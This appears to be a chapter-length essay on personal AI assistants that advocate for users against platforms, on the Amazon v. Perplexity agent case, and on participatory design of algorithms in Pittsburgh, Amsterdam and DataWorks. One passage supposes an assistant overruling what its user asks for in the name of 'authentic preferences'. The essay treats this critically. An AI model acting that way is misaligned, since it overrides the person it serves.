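The first principle is richness of preferences. A job site that predicts people's next job from their past ones will keep showing hotel work to a hotel receptionist with 12 years' experience who wants to become a paralegal. If the receptionist clicks on a hotel vacancy because the rent is due, the click reinforces the prediction. The assistant would ask the receptionist directly what work they want and pass the answer to the site. Amber Young also wants it to learn what the user finds oppressive and to warn of trade-offs.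 Telling the site that you would accept lower pay to change careers might bring more interviews but worse offers. What people say they want can mislead, and the approach works only if the site uses the information. If the site accepts nothing but a job history, the assistant can only search elsewhere.

The second principle is to recognise when the user's goals conflict with the platform's. In Grant's example, the assistant helps a home buyer present the facts that will get the best price on a loan. The bank and the buyer both want the loan to go ahead, but the bank prefers a higher rate. On a $300,000 mortgage over 30 years, paying 6.2% instead of 6.5% saves $59 a month, or about $21,000 in total. An assistant could notice that a quote is high for someone with this buyer's record, mention regular overtime pay missing from the form, and collect rival quotes. It must not hide a debt the bank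 asks about, because that would be fraud.

Personalised storytelling, the third principle, means telling different things to different audiences. Kane and colleagues suggest that a user might share everything with a spouse, slightly less with children and even less with a potential employer. The assistant could also find mistakes in the data a platform holds. Amber Young thinks the assistant might let people sell their own data instead of leaving the profit to platforms.

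Silence protects people less than this suggests, because others draw conclusions from it. Suppose five people apply for a flat, with savings of $0, $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Each has an assistant that can prove the amount to the landlord or say nothing. If all five say nothing, the landlord assumes the average, $20,000, so the two richest gain by showing their savings. The average among the other three is then $10,000, so the applicant with $20,000 has a reason to show theirs, and then so does the one with $10,000. The landlord correctly concludes that the last applicant has nothing. The poorest applicant loses their privacy even though every assistant did its best for its user. A law against asking would prevent this, as some American states have done by barring employers from asking about past pay.

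The fourth principle is to offer alternative perspectives. When a news feed keeps supplying the kind of article a person has clicked on before, the assistant would add other kinds, check facts, and explain who produced an article and why. Kane and colleagues hope this will encourage critical consciousness. But this principle can conflict with the first, since some people want only news that fits their views. People may also think highly of a feed that informs them badly, as in Burton and colleagues' experiment. An assistant that learned from its user's ratings would gradually drop the alternative articles.

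### Hiding one search among 200

Amber Young's most concrete example of storytelling is a medical search. The assistant sends the search engine hundreds of queries about different conditions and shows the user only the results for the user's real query. If the platform can't tell which of 200 queries is real, it has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing right.

The user's next click can reveal which query was real. If they open a page about Parkinson's disease through the search engine's link, the platform records the click, and the 199 decoy queries that got no clicks no longer hide the real one. To prevent this, the assistant would have to open the same number of pages for each decoy, so a user who reads three pages would generate 600 visits.

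The queries also have to be equally believable. If someone's past purchases make diabetes 50 times as likely as each of the other 199 conditions, the platform can infer a 20% chance that diabetes is the real query (50/(50 + 199)).

Repeated searches can also reveal which condition the user is really looking up. Suppose the assistant draws 199 fresh decoys each week from a list of 999 other conditions, while the user keeps searching for the same one. Each decoy has about a 20% chance of coming up again the following week. About 40 conditions besides the real one will have appeared in both of the first two weeks, eight in all of the first three, and only one or two in all four. Reusing the same 199 decoys would prevent this, but only if the designer anticipates the problem. TrackMeNot, a browser add-on from 2006, hid people's searches among random ones, and researchers later trained software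 to pick out many of the real ones.

Decoys can cause problems even when they work. A platform that takes them as real may treat a healthy person as seriously ill, and if everyone used them, search engines would have to answer 200 times as many queries. A search engine that doesn't record who asked would protect most people with less trouble, provided they could trust it.

### Bargaining alone and together

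When the user and the platform want different things, Amber Young proposes that the assistant seek a compromise and, if that fails, coordinate users for collective action. A single user has little bargaining power. For example, a platform might earn $40 a year from each of 10 million users, some of whom want a change to the feed that would cost it $5 million a year. One user who threatens to leave puts only $40 a year at risk. If 125,000 users, or 1.25% of the total, were willing to leave together, the platform could lose $5 million a year by refusing, which is as much as the change would cost.

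None of them wants to leave first, because their friends are still there. Assistants could collect promises to leave that take effect only once 125,000 people have made them. This is probably the most valuable thing an assistant could do that a person can't easily do alone. It still depends on people keeping their promises, and a platform would be tempted to wait and see whether they do.

There is little evidence on how well software bargains for people. In 2025 Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models haggle as buyers and sellers of consumer products. The choice of model made a significant difference to the deal, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. Models have improved since then, but sellers can use the better ones too. The experiment didn't test what happens when a platform refuses to bargain.

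Kane and colleagues expect platforms to remain more powerful than assistants at first. They envision a longer-term future in which assistants and platforms have more equal power, and a certification body and audit committees encourage compliance with standards. An auditor could, for example, give an assistant the same shopping request twice, changing only which seller pays the assistant's maker, and refuse to certify it if its advice changed.

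### The companion proposal for workplaces

Young, Majchrzak and Kane (2021), in *Organizing workers and machine learning tools for a less oppressive workplace*, apply Freire's ideas to jobs in which people work with machine learning tools. They propose reorganising the partnership between workers and tools through four processes: awakening a critical consciousness, enabling "role freedom", creating incentives and sanctions for accountability, and identifying alternative futures. They don't call for human control of the tools or for separating workers from them.

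In a warehouse where a tool sets hourly targets, workers might first learn that it maximises parcels per hour regardless of injuries. Role freedom could mean they help correct the tool as well as follow it. The company could cut managers' bonuses when injuries rise. Workers and managers could also plan a version of the tool that moves people off heavy work before they get hurt.

Young and colleagues offer this as a theory of how work should be organised and don't report a trial. Its main weakness is that the employer has to agree to it. A personal assistant can act without a platform's agreement, but only the company can change a manager's bonus, and the company may be profiting from the pace that causes the injuries. A union might win some of these changes, which suggests that critical consciousness matters most when workers also have a way to apply pressure.

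### Personal agents on sale in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced agents called Dots, which rival Meta's agent, Muse. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away. Each Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions.

Users choose what these agents work on, but the companies that train the underlying models decide how the agents behave. OpenAI (2026) monitors GPT-6 Astra, the model that powered Dots at launch, for cases where an agent may have misunderstood its instructions, and may pause the conversation so that the user can decide what to do. This is useful for checking whether the agent is doing what the user asked, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a conflict of interest. For example, a user who is asked to approve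 a $900 flight doesn't learn from the request that a similar one was available for $700.

Meta would have a conflict of interest in building an emancipatory assistant, because it earns most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The assistant might advise someone to spend less time on Instagram, or organise Instagram users against a change to the feed.

OpenAI charges subscribers for Dots, which gives it a reason to please them, but a company can also take money from sellers. The news report *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, from July 2025, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company could charge a 2% fee on sales made through its "deep research" software. OpenAI would then earn $8 from the sale of a $400 vacuum cleaner, but only $5 from a $250 one. The fee was only an idea, for a different product,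 and there is no sign that Dots favour expensive goods, though a buyer would find such favouritism hard to detect.

The agents also need to know a lot about their users. Muse and Dots can access people's emails, logins and calendars, and some agents report phone notifications, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, written about an earlier OpenAI agent, warns that such tools could create new datasets about people, share them on an unprecedented scale and store them out of the user's reach.

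Of Kane and colleagues' principles, these agents do best on richness of preferences, because people can explain what they want in ordinary language. They do worst on personalised storytelling, because a user who wants to keep a fact from an employer or a shop may first have to let OpenAI or Meta see it.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and browse and buy products. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits so that Amazon could identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court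 ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

Amazon had a precedent in its favor. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Facebook could shut out the company Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their logins with it. If that rule covered agents, a platform could exclude any emancipatory assistant by sending its maker a letter.

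The same appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity on August 4, 2026. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer, which requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The judges therefore decided that the user enters Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose people to criminal charges for using agents (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals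 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision is good news for assistants that run on a person's own machine, but it may not protect a Dot, which browses from the cloud, so OpenAI's computers would request the page from Amazon. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, thinks the ruling gives courts reason to look closely at what an agent's maker does. Beyond some point, which is not yet clear, the maker would become the one responsible.

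The judges also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and the law firm Pearl Cohen expects future disputes to be mainly about contracts. If those terms banned agents, Amazon could close the account of a customer who used one. Closure would most hurt people who depend on their accounts, such as housebound people who order their groceries from Amazon.

Amazon has some reasonable grounds for wanting control, since an agent may buy the wrong thing and websites need to be able to keep out hostile software. But Amazon also sells advertisements meant for human shoppers, and loses money if an agent ignores them. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the laws, according to the institute's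 *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. A fair compromise would require agents to identify themselves, and would bar platforms from excluding or overcharging them without a security reason. Without the second rule, a company like Perplexity has good reason not to identify its agent.

### Who would have an assistant

The people with the most to gain from an assistant may be the least likely to use one. Grant cites a Norwegian survey that found low awareness of algorithms was most common among the least educated, although 98% of people in Norway have internet access. Price can also be a barrier. OpenAI first offered Dots only on its more expensive plans, and *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company introduced a $500 monthly plan at the event where it unveiled Dots.

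People without assistants could end up worse off than before. If a bank needs an average rate of 6.5% and assistants get 40 of its 100 borrowers a rate of 6.2%, the bank can recover the difference by charging the other 60 borrowers 6.7%.

These assistants quickly got cheaper. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that by December, Dots were available to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026). Libraries, unions and legal aid offices could also run assistants for people who would never look for one. That would solve much of the access problem, but it wouldn't give everyone an equally good assistant, and the haggling experiment suggests that people with weaker models get worse deals.

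### A way out for one person

Someone whose assistant gets them a cheaper mortgage has less reason to care how the bank treats everyone else. Freire writes that a peasant promoted to overseer often becomes more of a tyrant than the landowner. The promotion changes the peasant's position but not the system. Even if an assistant makes no one a tyrant, it could leave a campaign without the confident, well-informed users who might otherwise have led it.

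Kane and colleagues can answer that their assistant is meant to organise users as well as serve them individually. There is some precedent for software that leads to organising. Turkopticon lets people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site review the clients who post the tasks. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) traces the tool's history from 2009 to 2024 as a move from software to worker organising. But Turkopticon was for workers as a group from the start, since a review is useful only to other people. A personal agent can be useful to one person alone, so its designer would have to build in a reason for users to come together.

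### Uncovering what a person really wants

In Grant's account, the assistant begins by helping people uncover their "authentic preferences and desires". An assistant could use this aim to justify overruling what people ask for. If someone asks for celebrity news, it might decide that they would really rather read about politics. People may accept its decision, just as many users of the mock news service accepted the reading types it gave them. A company that earned commission on holidays would also have a motive to conclude that its users authentically wanted to travel.

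Amber Young says the goal is to protect users from control without controlling them. Friends and teachers also influence what people want, but the danger comes from influence that the user can't see or refuse. An assistant could record the user's aims in the user's own words, tell the user when and why it was departing from them, and return to them on request. Its designers could follow these rules without knowing which wishes were authentic.

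### Freedom as a gift

Freire writes that "Freedom is acquired by conquest, not by gift", and that the teaching must develop "with, not for, the oppressed". An assistant that experts design and a company delivers looks much like a gift. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) use Freire to criticise the idea of well-meaning technologists as liberators of marginalised communities. They cite Kane and colleagues among earlier work with emancipatory aims, but they want designers to leave platforms deliberately unfinished so that communities can take them over and rebuild them.

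Freire leaves some room for help. The contents page of *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1968) summarises liberation as "not a gift, not a self-achievement, but a mutual process". A tenant who hires a lawyer to sue a landlord is still the one suing, and a user who gets help from an assistant need not be any more passive.

Much depends on whether the user learns anything. An assistant that silently gets its user a better mortgage teaches them nothing about lending. One closer to Freire's ideas would show the user how the bank set the price and which other borrowers paid too much, even if it would be quicker just to haggle. It would also let people change the assistant. A tenants' union, for example, could add a check for illegal fees to its members' assistants and share it with other unions. Mitra and colleagues point out that communities have long adapted everyday technology to their own needs,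 and that they usually can't build their own because they lack resources and legitimate access to a system's inner workings. A tenants' union with a subscription to Dots or Muse would still depend on OpenAI or Meta for that access.

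## Who decides on the objective, and whether to build the system

Tenants who rely on an assistant from OpenAI or Meta have no say in what those companies build. An organisation that wants to give people a say can consult them, which means asking for their views and then making its own decision. It can also let them choose the objective, or let them refuse the system altogether. For the lender, the difference would look like this:

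| | What borrowers can do | What the lender must do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Comment on the plan to refuse anyone above 20% | Listen |
| Choice of objective | Decide how many good borrowers to turn away for each default avoided | Use their answer |
| Refusal | Decide that no model should score them | Manage without one |

People can have the power to shape a system without the power to block it, or the reverse. Borrowers who set the threshold may be unable to stop the lender from scoring them, and those with a veto may have no influence over a model they allow.

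### Models that vote on food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) let people choose an objective for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food about to expire, the charity's dispatchers pick a food pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often picked whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food tends to stay there. The staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance.

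The researchers recruited 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The method had six steps.

1. Pick the factors. The researchers took eight from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since an organisation last received food.
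2. Compare pairs. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose who should get the donation. A computer then found the weights that best explained that person's choices.
3. Write rules. Participants who wanted to could also assign points to each factor themselves.
4. Choose a model. The researchers showed participants both of their models without saying which was which, and pointed out where the two disagreed. Of the 15 people who got this far, ten chose the model learned from their comparisons and five chose their own rules.
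5. Vote. For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the eligible organisations. If there are m of them, the one in position k gets m − k points. This is known as the Borda count.
6. Decide. A dispatcher sees the 12 organisations with the most points, along with how each group of participants ranked them, and picks one.

The model learned from comparisons is a weighted sum, like a feed's ranking formula. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −1 for every ten minutes of driving and +1 for every ten percentage points of poverty. A pantry ten minutes away in an area with 10% poverty scores 0. One 30 minutes away in an area with 50% poverty scores 2, so the volunteer's model ranks it higher.

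All but one of the participants thought that votes should depend on people's roles. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Here is an invented vote on three pantries, in which everyone within a group agrees:

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Near | Middle | Far |
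| Recipient organisations | 24 | Far | Middle | Near |
| Volunteers | 19 | Middle | Far | Near |
| Donors | 11 | Far | Middle | Near |

The middle pantry wins with 119 points, against 92 for the near one and 89 for the far one. If only first choices counted, the near pantry would win on the staff's votes alone.

The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them, and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them. Leaving them out of the vote can change who gets the food. In the example, if they had 100 votes and ranked the far pantry first and the middle one second, the far pantry would win by 289 points to 219. All but one of the participants were white, and Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely next time.

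### What the vote changed

Lee and colleagues tested the result on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Collective model |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
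| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On paper, the dispatchers could have done better on both need and distance, so the charity didn't have to choose between them. Some of their choices may have had good reasons that the records don't show, such as a pantry that couldn't take more food that day.

The vote itself may have done little to make the distribution more even. Picking an eligible organisation at random would have made it more even still, with an index of 32. Much of the improvement probably came from ending the dispatchers' habit of choosing organisations they remembered. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' views mattered, because neither the dispatchers nor random choice favoured those areas. But nobody tested a model designed by the staff alone, so the study can't show how much the other groups added.

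The way the researchers asked also affected what people said they wanted. One staff member wrote rules that favoured poor areas but favoured short drives when choosing between pairs, and kept the model based on those choices as closer to what mattered in practice. Another had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time and was surprised to find that many didn't.

Participants chose the weights, but the charity had already decided it wanted an algorithm. That may not matter much when the algorithm only suggests where to send food. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes later work with an international food rescue organisation on using the method more widely.

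### Public input on chatbot rules

Companies have also asked the public how chatbots should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules, then trained an experimental model to follow them. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

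The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec*, includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to involve members of the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

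The figure is less reassuring than it looks because the participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself and OpenAI chose the prompts. The AI model had also learned from data about human preferences, so its judgments may have matched people's because of that data rather than the written rules. OpenAI acknowledges these limits.

Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". OpenAI rejected participants' wish for more political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

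OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content, since a person ranking one answer can't see what a million personalised messages would do to an election. But the process was a consultation, because OpenAI picked the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt, and it didn't ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the disagreements easier to see by publishing the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 prompts, along with a short list of up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for Islamic context, while others ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list for that prompt contains neither. Hitzig and colleagues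 warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants. They also state that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's, so publishing them doesn't commit the company to anything.

These exercises assumed that the companies would keep building chatbots. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to consider how fast the technology should advance. Such an assembly could discuss what OpenAI's survey left out, but governments would have to enforce its conclusions.

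### Welfare recipients tell Amsterdam to stop

Amsterdam consulted the people its welfare model, Smart Check, would affect, and they told the city not to build it. The city's Participation Council has 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with the council twice more, according to the Pulitzer Center. In response to the council's comments, the city cut the number of inputs and left out age.

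In March 2022 the members still opposed the model, writing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. But the fraud rate alone isn't enough to show that the experiment was disproportionate, since the model also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave a person owing money later. The city had projected that Smart Check would save up to 125 people from debt collection, but the city could also have prevented honest mistakes by helping people fill in their forms, without treating anyone as a suspect.

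The city went ahead, testing the model that May and beginning a live pilot the following year. It ended the pilot because of doubts about bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the full council would never have supported the project and said there was "too much emotion" in the group.

Amsterdam's elected politicians didn't make the decision to go ahead with the pilot either. They learned about it in the month it was due to begin, after years of work, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, saw that they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. A city can defend overruling a body like this if elected politicians make the decision, because they answer to everyone, while the body's members speak for one group.

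When Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, was told that the caseworkers were biased too, van der Vliet answered that the council had always said so. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with excessive paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Equalizing the false positive rate would address none of these problems.

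### Workers who halted a labelling project

*When Workers Want to Say No* (DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a more successful refusal at DataWorks, a small data firm inside an American university. The firm trains adults from communities with little access to computing careers and pays them a salary to clean and label data. For about three and a half months, its workers attended weekly workshops on machine learning and justice, which drew on Freire's idea of critical consciousness.

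A few months later, a researcher at another institution hired DataWorks to label whether short statements were in African American Vernacular English. Some statements came from social media and others from an algorithm that the client knew was flawed and wanted to improve. The workers, all Black Americans, objected that they knew a Southern way of speaking and couldn't judge how people talk in Chicago or Los Angeles. Many of the statements were also offensive. The workers then began to doubt the project itself and asked, among other things, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?"

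The workers stopped and asked to meet the client. The first meeting went badly, but the client returned with a profanity filter, an option to mark a statement as "concerning" and space for comments. The workers finished one batch. The second batch still contained offensive material, so they stopped again. This time the lead researcher came in person, agreed to stricter filtering and put a Black doctoral student in charge of the work. The workers turned down a request to write translations, because they "could not represent all Black people". They wrote an agreement on how the client could and couldn't use the data, and went back to work after the client signed it.

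Several unusual conditions made this possible. The workers could talk directly to the client, and they received their normal pay while the work was on hold. By contrast, someone paid 10 cents a label who does 150 an hour would lose $600 by stopping for a 40-hour week. The client had also chosen DataWorks for its workers' knowledge of the language and couldn't easily replace them. Even so, DiSalvo and colleagues admit that such an agreement is almost impossible to enforce, so the workers have little recourse if the client breaks it. The account comes from researchers who help run DataWorks. They drew on the workers' weekly reflections, but none of the workers is an author.

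### The argument for refusing the tool

The DataWorks staff used refusal to get a better project. Other critics think redesign is the wrong remedy for many systems, whoever controls it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The main harm comes from what an institution does, such as treating welfare applicants as suspects, and not from its tool's mistakes.
2. A fairer tool leaves the institution doing the same thing.
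3. The tool makes the institution look more legitimate and cheaper to run, so it lasts longer and does more.
4. People would suffer less harm without the tool.
5. So they should refuse it, or dismantle it if it already exists.

Dan McQuillan's 2022 book *Resisting AI* makes a broad version of this case. He believes that AI's way of sorting people suits institutions that ration help and control the poor, and wants workers' and people's councils to resist it. Abolitionists, who want to replace prisons and police rather than reform them, apply similar reasoning to the software these institutions use. Data for Black Lives, whose videos the DataWorks workshops used, calls for abolishing big data.

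The harm sometimes lies in the institution rather than the tool, and one way to check is to imagine a tool that never makes mistakes. A perfect measure of illness would resolve most of the complaint about the hospital tool that predicted cost, so the fault there was mainly in the tool. A perfect version of Smart Check would never send an investigator to someone who had filled in the form correctly, but it would leave benefits just as low and officials just as distrustful. For some tools, it is hard to say what "perfect" would mean. In 2020 more than 1,000 researchers and others signed an open letter against a study that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. They argued that no such system could be free of racial bias, because a biased justice system decides who counts as a criminal.

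Many fairness methods make a tool fairer but leave the institution unchanged. Ben Green and Lily Hu made a related point in their 2018 paper *The Myth in the Methodology*, where they criticised researchers for turning moral and political disputes into technical ones. But some redesigns change what the institution does. Hans de Zwart, who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. The city would still be sorting people by their data, which some of them might resent, but it would also give money to people the present system misses.

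The third premise, that a fairer tool strengthens the institution, combines two claims. One is that the tool lowers costs, which lets the institution act against more people. Suppose a city's caseworkers order 1,000 investigations a year and half are unjustified, so they wrongly investigate 500 people. A better model cuts the unjustified share to 40%, but screening is now so cheap that the city orders 2,000 investigations and wrongly investigates 800 people. If the city had kept to 1,000 investigations, the number would have fallen to 400. This is a strong reason to limit how often an institution may use a tool, and a reason to refuse the tool if nobody can enforce the limit.

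Evidence is mixed on whether fairness work and participatory design make a system seem more legitimate. *Rethinking Fairness*, Lindsay Weinberg's 2022 survey of critiques, covers the complaint that companies use fairness measures to avoid regulation, as well as "predatory inclusion", in which a system brings in marginalised people on harmful terms. For example, face recognition that works better on dark skin might mainly help police track more Black people. In Pittsburgh, eight participants came to view the food charity more favourably after helping to design its algorithm. The charity may well have earned that goodwill, but an unjust agency could win it in the same way. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the city's bias tests gave its critics evidence, the project collapsed, and a welfare policy adviser who had supported it now says the city won't use AI to evaluate applicants again.

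### What happens after a refusal

The hardest claim to support is that people would be better off without the tool. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, in 2020. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had campaigned against it for years, but the police attributed the decision to budget cuts. The department still used data to direct its patrols.

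Abolitionists can reply that removing the software is only one step towards their goal of fewer patrols and investigations. They can add that clerks checking payslips by hand could hardly have done harm on the scale of Robodebt. But if a campaign wins only that first step, clerks may go back to making the decisions, with nobody measuring what they do.

Building a model can also expose an institution's aims, because someone has to write down what the model should maximise. When the Pittsburgh staff compared their models, they found that some of them had been favouring mid-sized organisations and others larger ones. A welfare office that had to put a number on the harm of investigating an innocent person might find that it had been treating that harm as zero. Disclosure only helps if outsiders can see the number and act on it. Amsterdam released its model and results to reporters, but few institutions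 are as open.

Refusing to build or use a system may also harm people who had no part in the decision. If 412 Food Rescue gave up its algorithm, pantries in poor areas would probably get less food. If the DataWorks staff had stopped work for good, the client might have dropped a project meant to make language technology work for more dialects, and Black users might have kept getting worse results. Or the client might have hired people who understood the dialect less well. When the workers declined to write translations, they recognised that they couldn't speak for all Black people. People who refuse a tool on behalf of others can't speak for all of them either.

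That is a reason to consult more of the people affected, and it doesn't give the builder permission to go ahead. People can often refuse a tool that offers them something, such as a medical screening, without stopping others from accepting it. When a tool investigates or punishes people, they usually can't refuse individually. For example, an applicant who opts out of fraud checks may get no benefits. The only real chance to refuse such a tool is through a collective decision.

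### Unpaid work and the appearance of consent

Mona Sloane and colleagues doubt that inviting people to participate solves much. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first circulated in 2020, they point out that machine learning already depends on people's participation, much of it unpaid or unrecognised. For example, people label images when they solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents a brief consultation as if people had shared in the decision.

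The Pittsburgh project offered participants $10 an hour, so the charge of unpaid labour doesn't quite fit it. But someone who attended all the sessions would have earned only about $50 for helping to build an algorithm that the charity could use for years. People might reasonably volunteer that time to a food charity, but it is harder to justify asking welfare recipients to spend unpaid evenings improving a system that will investigate them, while the same project pays its consultants.

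Consultation can end up looking like consent, as happened in Amsterdam. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), a notice about the project, describes it as work done with a citizen panel and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The notice doesn't mention that the council told the city to stop, so a reader would naturally assume that the council had approved. The credit itself is accurate, because the council's comments did improve the model, but members who wanted no model at all also helped make it more presentable.

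A project can be called participatory in any of these cases. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects described this way lack a shared set of principles. Asking what would have happened if the participants had said no is more informative than the label.

### When participation shifts power

Amsterdam could have given the Participation Council's refusal some force without giving 15 unelected people a veto. For instance, if the council advised against a system, a rule could bar the city from testing it on real applicants until elected politicians had debated the advice and voted in public. The politicians could still approve the system, but they would have to answer for it. The rule would work best before the city had put years of work into the system. The council would also need money to hire its own expert and pay its members for their time, and the right to have its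 advice printed wherever the city claims to have consulted it.

Workers need a different kind of protection. DataWorks employees could refuse work because they were still paid, and a union contract could guarantee the same elsewhere. The DataWorks employees' agreement with their client would be stronger as a contract with a fixed penalty for misusing the data, though they would still have to discover the misuse. Chatbot users have no elected council or employer to turn to. OpenAI can survey them and ignore their answers, unless a law requires it to publish the answers it rejects and justify rejecting them.

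Even real power can go to the wrong people. The Pittsburgh participants gave nearly half the votes to the staff and none to the people who ate the food. Lee and colleagues haven't tested their method where opinions are polarised, and they suggest limiting it to choices that people could justify by widely shared principles. Suppose a city let all its residents choose the objective of a welfare model, and 60% wanted tougher checks on migrants. The vote would be democratic, but it would leave migrants worse off than a cautious official would. Migrants would need their own representatives when the city drew up the options, and a court that could strike down the result.
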